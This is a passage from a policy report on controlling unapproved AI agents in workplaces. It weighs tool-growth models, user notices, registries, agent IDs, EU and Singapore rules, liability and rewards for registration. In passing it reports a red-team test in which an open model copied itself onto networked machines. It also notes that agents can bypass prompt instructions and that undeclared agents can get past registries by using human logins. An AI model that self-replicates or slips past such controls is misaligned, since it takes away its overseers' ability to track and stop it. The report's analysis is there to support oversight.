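The 27 cases are not a representative sample. The researchers asked interviewees for cases they considered critical or revealing, so the proportions in the table may not apply to other organisations. Every system had already been discovered, so the study cannot show how discovery affected the number of shadow systems.

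### Seeing tools and retiring them

Canale and Soulis's growth model, used earlier to show the effect of approved alternatives, can also separate the effect of seeing the scripts and other tools that agents create from the effect of removing them. The table uses the same illustrative values as before, with every employee using an unapproved agent and the organisation starting with no agent-created tools.

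| Monthly retirement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.0 per employee | 22.3 | 47.9 | No limit |
| 15% | 4.6 per employee | 7.1 | 8.4 | 10 |

The model has no term for how many tools the organisation can see. A perfect detector would report the rise from 8 to 48 tools per employee, but it would not slow it unless somebody used the reports to retire tools or prevent new ones.

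Visibility still affects how much retirement is possible. Some tools disappear without anyone looking for them, because people stop using them. Suppose these account for the 5%. Let *v* be the share of all tools that the organisation can see and *c* the share of those that it deliberately retires each month. The total retirement rate is then

δ = 0.05 + v × c

To reach 15%, the organisation needs v × c = 10%. If it can see every tool, it must retire 10% of them a month. If it can see only a third, which is roughly what one security vendor estimated from its own customers, it must retire 30% of the tools it sees each month. If it can see only 5%, retiring all of those every month would not stop the growth. However many tools it can see, visibility does not slow the growth if it retires none of them.

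Solving the whole problem through retirement would also take a lot of work. Canale and Soulis note that ten tools per employee is ten times the level their model gives for shadow IT without agents. To return to one tool per employee through retirement alone, the organisation would have to retire 60% of the stock every month. It would probably do better to limit what agents can create as well. It can do this with allowlists and narrower permissions, without first finding every tool.

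No one has measured the rate at which agent-made tools create other tools. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 177,436 tools that agents can use, in which tools that change things, rather than only read data, rose from 27% to 65% of use in little more than a year. That is evidence that agents are taking more actions, but not that what they create is reproducing.

The model also assumes that growth can continue indefinitely. In a real organisation, employees have limited attention, computing costs money, and people run out of useful tasks to automate. Canale and Soulis do not claim that any organisation has reached the point of exponential growth.

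The model is also limited because it counts the number of tools rather than the harm they cause. An organisation that retired only the five most dangerous scripts out of 1,000 might greatly reduce its risk while hardly changing the total. It could also reduce the number of unapproved tools by approving them all, but any that created other tools would continue to do so, just as the bank's marketing database kept running after the bank officially listed it.

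### Whether notices change behaviour

Canale and Soulis chose to have Agent Detector notify users instead of blocking agents partly because blocking could drive agents out of sight. They also expect most users of unapproved agents to be acting in good faith. For these people, they argue, the most effective measure is often to explain that a policy exists, which tools it permits and whom to ask. An organisation that wants to block an agent can already do so with other software.

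The notice reappears as long as the agent remains, and the program records which version of the policy the user acknowledged. By contrast, Microsoft's deployment guidance describes its discovery of local agents as silent, so users receive no notice. Silent discovery gives the security team a list but gives the analyst no new reason to change what she is doing.

Canale and Soulis did not test whether their notice persuades anyone to remove an agent. Their proposed field study would not settle this either, because the detector would run silently.

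The closest experimental evidence concerns infected devices on home networks. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* reports a randomised trial with 220 customers of a medium-sized internet provider. Their devices were infected with Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected equipment such as cameras and uses it in attacks. Some customers received an email about the infection. The provider quarantined the connections of others, restricting their internet access and showing them a notice about the problem. A control group received no notice.

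Quarantine with a notice removed 92% of the infections within 14 days, while email alone had no observable effect compared with no notice. This suggests that people may ignore information until it comes with an interruption, although the trial could not fully separate the effects of the two. Some customers might not have read the email, while quarantined customers had an immediate reason to find out why their connection had stopped working.

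Email appears to have done better in a separate comparison of customers whose servers attackers could use to amplify their attacks. Of the quarantined customers, 87% fixed the problem, compared with 76% of those who received only an email. But more than half of the customers who received no notice also stopped having a vulnerable server, partly because many of the servers were online only briefly, so much of the 76% can't be credited to the email.

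Agent Detector's notice is harder to miss than an email but weaker than quarantine, because the analyst can acknowledge it and continue working. She also has a reason to keep her agent, which she installed to save time, whereas a customer with malware gains nothing from the infection. But her employer could discipline her for ignoring the notice, while an internet provider has no such power over its customers.

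An employer could test the notice by showing it on half of its laptops, chosen at random, and running the detector silently on the rest. After a few weeks, it could compare how many unapproved agents were still in use in each group. It would also have to check whether employees had moved their agents to other devices.

Repeated notices may also lose their effect. In the version that Canale and Soulis evaluated, even users who have only approved tools see the notice at every hourly scan. They suggest that organisations will probably want fewer reminders and should measure how often users need them.

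A notice can be worthwhile even if nobody removes an agent because of it. Under European data-protection law, an employer must inform employees when it collects data about them. French law also prohibits collecting employees' personal information with a device they were not told about in advance. Canale and Soulis say the notice can help meet the general duty to inform but cannot replace properly informing the whole workforce before monitoring begins. Informing employees protects them from hidden surveillance, whether or not it changes the number of agents.

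### A public list with and without a deadline

CISA's vulnerability catalog allows a rough comparison between organizations that only have information and those that must also act on it. Anyone can read the catalog's deadline for fixing each vulnerability, but *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive that established the catalog, makes those deadlines binding only on US federal agencies.

Edwards used Bitsight's internet scans to measure how quickly organisations fixed vulnerabilities in the catalog. On average, federal agencies fixed 63% more of them by the deadline than other organisations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical vulnerabilities with a one-week deadline, the agencies fixed 53.6% in time and the others 34.2%. The duty seems to have helped, but agencies still missed the deadline for almost half of the critical ones.

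The agencies had a better record even though their duty was fairly weak. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports that the 2021 directive required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise them for missing deadlines. Having to explain a delay to another agency may have been enough to make some of them act.

Other differences between federal agencies and private companies might explain part of the gap, because the comparison was not an experiment. For example, federal agencies may have larger security budgets than a typical small company. Being a public body does not seem to explain the gap, since government organisations as a group were slow to fix vulnerabilities. Edwards attributes this slowness to state and local governments, which have no such duty. Bitsight could also detect only about a fifth of the vulnerabilities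 in the catalog, all on internet-facing systems.

The catalog itself may have sped up repairs, apart from the deadlines. Organisations took about 174 days to fix half of the catalog's vulnerabilities that Bitsight detected, compared with 621 days for other vulnerabilities. However, the catalog contains a larger share of critical vulnerabilities, which people tend to fix faster anyway. Organisations fixed critical vulnerabilities 2.6 times as fast if they were in the catalog, but fixed medium ones at almost the same speed either way. News of an attack might also prompt people to fix a vulnerability whether or not CISA lists it. According to SecurityWeek's *Faster Patching Pace Validates CISA’s KEV Catalog Initiative*, CISA credits the catalog with speeding up repairs at federal agencies. But those agencies received the catalog and the deadlines together, so it is unclear which one was responsible.

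The existing comparison is between organisations that could read a list and organisations that also had to act on it. A direct test would compare organisations that only had to list their systems with organisations that also had to fix them. CISA has a separate directive, BOD 23-01, on discovering devices on federal networks, but Edwards did not measure its effect.

An employer could apply the same idea to agents by giving each department two weeks to register, restrict or remove any high-risk agent that the security team finds. This should work best for agents with a known owner and an obvious remedy, such as withdrawing a permission. It would not have worked on MJ Rathbun, because nobody knew who its owner was.

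### How visibility can mislead

Visibility can also make matters worse. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise the idea that people can hold an algorithm to account by looking inside it. They argue that transparency without the power to change anything can make people cynical, and that an organisation can hide important facts by releasing too much information. Seeing a system's parts is also different from understanding how it interacts with the people and institutions around it.

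A security team could receive 10,000 agent log entries a day and overlook the five that mattered. The MJ Rathbun timeline was accurate and detailed, but it could not show what part the operator played in the attack. If staff report unapproved agents for months and nobody acts, they may reasonably stop reporting them.

False reassurance may be the greater danger. Suppose the analyst's employer sees that its inventory lists an owner for every agent, and decides it can safely give agents wider access to customer records. If the inventory is missing the agents that most need supervision, relying on it has led the employer to take on more risk. Canale and Soulis try to reduce this danger by requiring each scan to report what it could not examine, so that nobody assumes there are no agents just because the scan found none. That helps only if decision-makers read this warning as well as the total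 number of agents found.

Records can also shift blame without reducing harm. If an employer has a log showing that the analyst acknowledged a notice, it may find it easier to hold her responsible for a later mistake. But if she had no approved alternative and her manager expected the same amount of work, the acknowledgement is weak evidence of who could have prevented the mistake.

The main reply comes from Chan and colleagues, who argue for visibility because regulators cannot enforce a rule against an operator they cannot identify, and may not know which rules they need until they have seen how people use agents. The paper compares visibility into agents with existing oversight, such as employers monitoring staff, shareholders reading audits, and citizens requesting government records.

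In these examples, however, the people watching also have some power. An employer can dismiss an employee, shareholders can sometimes remove a company's managers, and citizens can vote. The comparison supports collecting information for someone who can act on it. It gives less support to relying on publicity alone to change an operator's behaviour, especially if the operator is anonymous.

The reply is also too strong if it means that all control requires visibility. An hourly limit on record changes, for example, works even if the employer does not know whether the analyst has an agent. But to stop one agent and leave the other 299 alone, the employer has to know which one is causing the problem.

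An employer should therefore look first at the log of changes to its customer database. The log would include the home agent's changes, and the employer can use it to undo mistakes or revoke the analyst's access. A list of the programs on her home computer might identify the agent more clearly, but it would intrude much further into her private life and give the employer no new way to stop the agent.

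## Which governance proposals assume enforcement that is missing

Suppose a law required every AI agent to carry an identifier, and the analyst ignored the law. Her home agent would keep updating customer records under her password, and nothing in the database would show that an identifier was missing. The same law might work well for companies that sell agents, because a regulator can find and fine them.

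Four questions help to establish which agents a proposal would affect:

- Who must act?
- What can they observe?
- What can they stop?
- What happens to an agent whose operator ignores the rule?

For some proposals, the answer to the last question is "nothing". That is a serious fault in a rule meant to restrain careless or malicious operators, but it matters much less in advice meant to help willing companies avoid mistakes.

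### Compulsory identifiers

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. Besides a unique code, the ID could include documentation about the system, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance.

In one scenario, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, and each gives its ID to a telephone company, which stores it with the call record. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the companies that ran the sub-agents and follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

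The police can do this only if the sub-agents have IDs. Chan and colleagues point out that the scammer could choose a company that does not issue IDs, or run the agents without a company. The telephone company could respond by refusing to connect agents without IDs. The police might also be able to trace the calls through internet addresses, in which case IDs would save time but not enable a new kind of investigation.

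A government could put the legal duty on services instead of operators, for example by requiring banks to obtain IDs from AI systems that make large payments. This is more practical, because a bank is easy to find, has a licence to lose and can hold the payment. But the rule has no effect when an agent pays through its user's login, because the bank does not know to ask for an ID.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem with interfaces built for software. An airline might receive requests from agents and from older price-comparison programs, which have no IDs. If it rejected every request without an ID, it would block these older programs along with the agents that lack IDs. Extending IDs to all software could be infeasible.

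The 2025 paper suggests giving agents a separate channel, which a service could make attractive by allowing more requests per minute than on its ordinary pages. If a harmful instruction began spreading from agent to agent, the service could close the agent channel and keep serving people. But if only 30% of agents used the channel, closing it would leave the other 70% connected. The paper also warns that agents may have less reason to use the channel as they get better at using web pages designed for people, which they had trouble with at the time.

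### Agents that users run themselves

The 2024 paper has no method for issuing IDs to agents that people run without a deployer. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the details to later work, but they suggest an automated service, again modelled on Let's Encrypt, from which agent software could request an ID.

If a strict mandate took effect before such a service existed, an honest hobbyist who connected her agent through the proper interface would be rejected because she had no ID to present. A dishonest operator would still get through by giving his agent a human login.

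If an operator builds one agent from several companies' models, each company can issue an ID only for its own part. People can also lend IDs, or use an agent with an ID to buy something for someone who lacks one.

Certification has a similar gap. An auditor could check that a cloud company runs only agents that have passed certain safety tests, but Chan and colleagues warn that this could be ineffective if many users modify and run their own agents. Certificates can even attract less trustworthy applicants. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with a privacy certificate from the company TrustArc were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one. A site that people already trusted had less to gain from the certificate.

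Neither paper recommends a law making IDs compulsory everywhere. In 2024, Chan and colleagues recommended only "limited experimentation", in which agents without IDs would keep access to services. A bank might limit how many payments such an agent could make instead of refusing them all. The objections above therefore apply much less to the papers' proposals than to such a law.

The best argument for agent IDs is the history of HTTPS, the protocol for encrypted connections to websites. HTTPS became the norm without a central authority forcing websites to adopt it, because browsers, search engines and other organisations promoted it, and browsers warned users about sites without it. Large companies could similarly refuse to deal with agents that had no ID, and most commercial agents would soon have one.

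The comparison with HTTPS holds only for agent-only interfaces, where a service can detect a missing ID just as a browser can detect a site without HTTPS. On pages that people also use, a missing ID reveals no more than a missing signature does. IDs could become common among commercial agents without affecting the analyst's home agent.

### A registry with legal force

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). An independent registry would record every agent and link it to an identified person or organisation that is legally responsible for it. That party would also sign a document, readable by both people and machines, that states what the agent may do.

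A program attached to the agent, called a legal interlock, would check each significant act against the document before the agent took it. If the document allowed the analyst's platform agent to correct addresses but not delete customers, the interlock would allow a correction and block a deletion. It could refer unclear cases to the responsible person.

Blycha and colleagues write that the design would prevent four failures "by construction within the registered population". "By construction" means that the design itself rules them out instead of making them less likely. The four failures are agents acting for a party that nobody can identify, the confused-deputy problem, the creation of unauthorised sub-agents, and transactions that nobody approved.

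The AULA proposal describes these as design claims that still need a formal specification and an account of possible attacks. The account would have to cover an interlock that forges or suppresses its own records, two parties whose interlocks agree on a false record, and a dishonest operator of the central system that holds the agents' legal status. A simulation comparing agents under AULA with agents under current controls was in progress in November 2026, with no results yet released.

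Even if all four claims proved correct, they would cover only registered agents. AULA relies mainly on registered parties refusing to deal with unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues concede that a participant "with means and motive can still operate outside the framework". Hardware can tie a robot's permissions to its body, but they know of no equivalent for a software agent that its operator moves to another computer.

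Refusal also depends on recognising the agent. In a table of failures and remedies, Blycha and colleagues describe an undeclared agent using an interface meant for people as a failure "prevented by construction at the organisation's own boundary". But their measures for separating agents from people include liveness checks, which test whether a human is present. The analyst could still pass the check and hand the session to her agent, and the database would then have no registration to look up, so "by construction" is too strong for this case.

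### How far registration would reduce harm

Blycha and colleagues argue that harm would fall in proportion to the share of agents that are registered. This would be true if registered and unregistered agents were equally dangerous before registration, but an operator who plans to commit fraud has an obvious reason not to register. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 agents are registered, and the other 100 cause half of all the harm. Even perfect control over the 900 could then prevent only half of the harm, not 90%.

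The strongest argument for the registry is that agents need goods and services from other parties. If nine out of ten banks, shops and cloud companies refused unregistered agents, an unregistered agent could openly use only the tenth. Each company that joined would make it harder to operate an unregistered agent. A company can also adopt the rule on its own, without a law. According to Blycha and colleagues, some banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because they cannot tell what the customer authorised.

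Registration of companies, vehicles and ships works similarly. It usually gives the victim of a fraud or collision someone to pursue, though it does not prevent every case. Registering agents would also help with what Blycha and colleagues call orphan agents, which keep running after the company responsible for them has dissolved or the person has died. An orphan's credentials would eventually expire, and registered parties would then refuse to deal with it.

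An agent that steals what it needs is harder to restrain. Blycha and colleagues discuss a test by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines in a network in four of five trials. The test was simplified, and the researchers had made the machines trivial to break into. A registry could stop such a copy from buying computing power or selling its work to registered parties. Blycha and colleagues accept that it would not stop the copy from taking over a poorly protected device, which is a problem for network security.

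Compulsory registration would burden people who run agents honestly. Someone would have to pay for the registry, decide disputes and protect the identities of registrants. Blycha and colleagues would keep names out of the public record and let the registrar disclose them as the law allows. They leave open how independent the registrar must be from the companies that run the rest of the system.

### Laws that require registration or disclosure

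Blycha and colleagues found no national digital identity system in force that covers AI agents. Vietnam has come closest to creating one. A draft law presented to its National Assembly in October 2026 would extend electronic identity to software, applications and digital services, and allow each to be linked to its owner or lawful manager. The law would not let another company check whether an agent was acting within its owner's instructions. The EU database covers providers of high-risk systems, and Blycha and colleagues note that it probably omits most agents.

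The EU's AI Act also places duties on deployers, which it defines as organisations or people that use an AI system in their work. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs. It must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. Regulators can fine a company that breaks these rules.

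These duties suit an employer that buys an agent to screen job applicants, because the employer can read the logs and switch the agent off. They work less well if a recruiter secretly uses her own agent to rank the same applicants. The employer cannot assign someone to oversee an agent it doesn't know about, and the logs may be on her computer. The high-risk rules would probably not cover the analyst's agent.

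Article 50 of the Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. This disclosure rule should work for a company's customer-service agent, because customers can complain and a regulator can inspect the product. It would have been harder to enforce against MJ Rathbun, whose operator was anonymous. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly concludes that disclosure is not enforceable when an undeclared agent can use the interface meant for people.

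The Act also set August 2026 as the starting date for the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's proposal to postpone the high-risk duties did not change that date.

The best defence of the disclosure duty is that most people use agents with their default settings. If commercial products identify themselves by default, an operator who wants to hide has to remove or avoid that feature, and many will not bother. A regulator also has to check only a few hundred products instead of millions of users.

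In the United States, Executive Order 14409 provides for the government to test the most powerful new models and for developers to voluntarily give it access before release. Blycha and colleagues point out that the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing or permits for new models. The order is also aimed at developers, so it gives nobody a way to stop an agent already running on a private computer.

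### Guidance for organisations

Governments have published more advice on agents than binding rules. Singapore's framework, launched in January 2026, is guidance for organisations, according to the digital ministry's announcement (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The security addendum that Singapore's Cyber Security Agency released in June is also voluntary, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

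In the current version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends that one central system issue and track the identities of all of an organisation's agents. Each identity should be linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. IMDA aims to prevent "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management.

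An employer can do this for agents it issues identities to, which excludes the analyst's laptop agent. If a department refused to use the system, management could withdraw its agents' identities or discipline its manager, but the framework would give the government no power to make management act.

IMDA acknowledges that an outside company's agents can be difficult to observe and control. It advises organisations to ask suppliers for information and for controls such as separate identities and logs. If a supplier can't provide them, IMDA recommends looking for an alternative or keeping the agent away from sensitive data. The pharmaceutical company MSD restricts agents built into suppliers' products to those products by default. MSD can enforce this rule because it controls access to its other systems, but an agent may still behave badly inside its own product.

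IMDA also released a case study on OpenClaw. It advises against installing the agent on a main work or personal device that contains sensitive data. It also recommends enforcing human approval through the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. An employee can install OpenClaw without ever reading this advice, and her employer would need one of the device controls described earlier to stop her.

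The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group released their *Careful adoption* guidance on 1 May (CISA, 2026). The guidance recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also recommends keeping a trusted registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or cryptographic key not in the registry.

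To compare the registry with the agents that are running, an organisation must find those agents, and the experiments on discovery suggest that it will miss some. It can deny an agent access without finding it, because it only needs to check credentials at its own systems. For example, a database that accepts only registered keys will refuse any agent without one.

This makes denial of access one of the more dependable recommendations in the official texts. But it doesn't stop the home agent as long as the database accepts the analyst's password. If the employer also required a registered device, the agent would have to run on a company laptop or work through one, where the employer has more ways to detect and restrict it.

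*When AI agents interact*, from Australia's National AI Centre, gives advice that depends even less on other people's cooperation. An organisation whose agent connects to anonymous people or their agents should assume an attack is possible and limit what its own agent can reach inside the organisation. It can do this without identifying the strangers or getting them to obey any rule.

NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative covers voluntary standards, and NIST has not finished its work on agent identity. A standard does not detect or stop agents on its own. The case for the initiative is that customers, insurers and regulators cannot demand a common method until one exists. Similarly, browsers could not warn people about sites without HTTPS until HTTPS was a workable protocol.

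These texts are addressed to organisations, which own databases, issue credentials and employ people, so the fact that an anonymous operator can ignore them alone does not make them failures. But a government would be wrong to cite them as evidence that it controls the agents in its economy.

### Liability

Liability can work without detecting every agent or stopping one in time, but it needs a victim who can show harm, a defendant whom a court can reach, and enough money to pay damages. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The customer knew which company had given him the information, so he did not need an agent registry to find someone to sue.

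The prospect of paying for damage can also make an operator more careful. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing $200,000 of damage, and a $1,000 safeguard would prevent it. The expected damage is $20,000, so a company that is certain to be held liable and can pay in full has good reason to buy the safeguard.

Now suppose the operator is anonymous, victims have a 50% chance of identifying her, and she has only $5,000. Her expected payment is

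0.10 × 0.50 × $5,000 = $250

which is less than the price of the safeguard. Liability gives her too little reason to buy it, even though she would cause the same damage. It therefore works best on operators who are identifiable and have money or insurance.

Legal rules could also reward carelessness. Under the law of agency, a person's liability for someone who acts for her depends partly on how much control she exercises. If courts applied this rule to AI agents, an operator could reduce her liability by supervising her agent less. Blycha and colleagues discuss this problem, which Kolt identified in *Governing AI Agents*. Kolt proposes dividing liability among designers, deployers and users according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it.

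Strict liability would remove part of the problem, because a victim would not have to prove that the operator was careless. Blycha and colleagues describe its use for agents as an open legal question and warn that companies might stop using agents if they could not manage or insure the risk. They think that recording an agent's permitted scope would make it harder for an operator to deny foreseeing its behaviour. But they admit that an operator's own document cannot settle what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and that its effect on outsiders' claims needs more study.

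The developer of a model or agent is often easier to find than its operator. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and components. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The court does not have to identify the defendant, though it may have to decide which safeguards were adequate.

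Suing developers also has limits. If the analyst gives her agent a bad instruction, the model may not be defective. A developer may also have little influence over a model that someone has downloaded and altered. It would be fairly easy to hold the analyst herself liable, but much harder to do the same to whoever ran MJ Rathbun.

### Rewards for compliance

A government can also reward operators for complying. Blycha and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for three levels of registration, modelled on company law. Basic registration would give an agent an identifier. Standard registration would add details such as the agent's function, its responsible deployer and the data it may use, and in return the deployer would receive some legal protection. Full registration would also require a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims, and a procedure for settling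 disputes.

The protection gives a company a reason to register even when failing to register would go undetected. The bond would help victims of an operator with few assets. Werbach's proposal does not depend on stopping an agent that departs from its registered function, because the bond and the dispute procedure apply afterwards.

An operator who ignored the scheme would lose these benefits, but her agent would keep running. That is acceptable if the aim is to bring ordinary businesses into a system of insurance and redress. The scheme is not much help against a fraudster, who expects to disappear before anyone makes a claim.

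Rewarding companies with legal protection for filling in a form also gives them a reason to describe their agents inaccurately, which may leave victims worse off than if the companies had never registered. The TrustArc example suggests that this is a real danger. A government could reduce the danger by withdrawing the protection when an agent acted outside its registered function, but someone would have to check the agent's records after an incident.

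### When partial coverage is enough

Most of these proposals share the defence that they can do a lot of good without covering every agent. This is convincing when the harm has to pass through a few places. Suppose 10,000 agents use a bank, and 50 of them make payments large enough to cause serious losses. The bank could ask for an ID and the customer's confirmation for every large payment through any channel, including the ordinary website, without having to identify the other 9,950 agents.

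Partial coverage also works when losses add up gradually. If a rule prevents 80% of fraudulent bookings, hotels lose much less money.

Requiring operators to register is much less useful when a single unregistered agent can do all the damage. If 99 companies prevent their agents from publishing a stolen customer list and one anonymous operator publishes it, the customers have still lost their privacy. The same is true of an attack on somebody's reputation. For harms like these, protecting the target, for example by limiting how many records any login can download, is safer than relying on every operator to register.

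Chan and colleagues note that tools for reviewing an agent's actions or undoing its mistakes help immediately, even if few people adopt them, whereas agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. An employer that can restore yesterday's customer records can repair the analyst's mistakes even if her agent is unregistered or unknown.

The table applies the four questions to each proposal. It assumes that a regulator or court is willing to use the powers it has.

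| Proposal | Who must act | What they can observe | What they can stop | If the operator ignores the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory agent IDs | Deployers issue IDs; banks and other services check them | IDs that agents present | Requests without an ID on interfaces only agents use | The agent can use a human login and continue |
| Legal registry (AULA) | Operators register; other parties refuse unregistered agents | Registered agents' identity, authority and recorded acts | Forbidden acts by registered agents, if the design works; dealings with agents they recognise as unregistered | The agent keeps running and can deal with anyone who does not check or is deceived |
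| EU duties on deployers | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Logs of systems they know about | Their own use of the system | A regulator can fine the organisation if it finds the breach; a hidden agent continues |
| EU disclosure duty | Providers of systems that deal with people | How their own products identify themselves | Release of a product that does not disclose | A regulator can pursue a known provider; an anonymous agent continues |
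| Singapore's framework and addendum | Organisations that choose to follow them | Agents to which they have issued identities, and whatever suppliers disclose | Those agents, and access to their own systems | No penalty under the guidance; other laws still apply |
| Five Eyes guidance | Organisations that choose to follow it | Registered agents and any others they discover | Access by unregistered agents and keys | The agent loses access where the organisation checks, unless it borrows a valid login |
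| NIST's standards initiative | Companies that choose to adopt the standards | Nothing until companies build the standards into products | Nothing until services require them | The agent continues |
| Liability | Victims and courts, after harm | Evidence of the harm and of who caused it | Usually nothing in time, though a court may order a known operator to stop | An identifiable operator may have to pay; an anonymous one may escape |
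| Rewards for registration | Operators who want legal protection | Details that operators register | Access to the protection | The operator loses the benefits and the agent continues |
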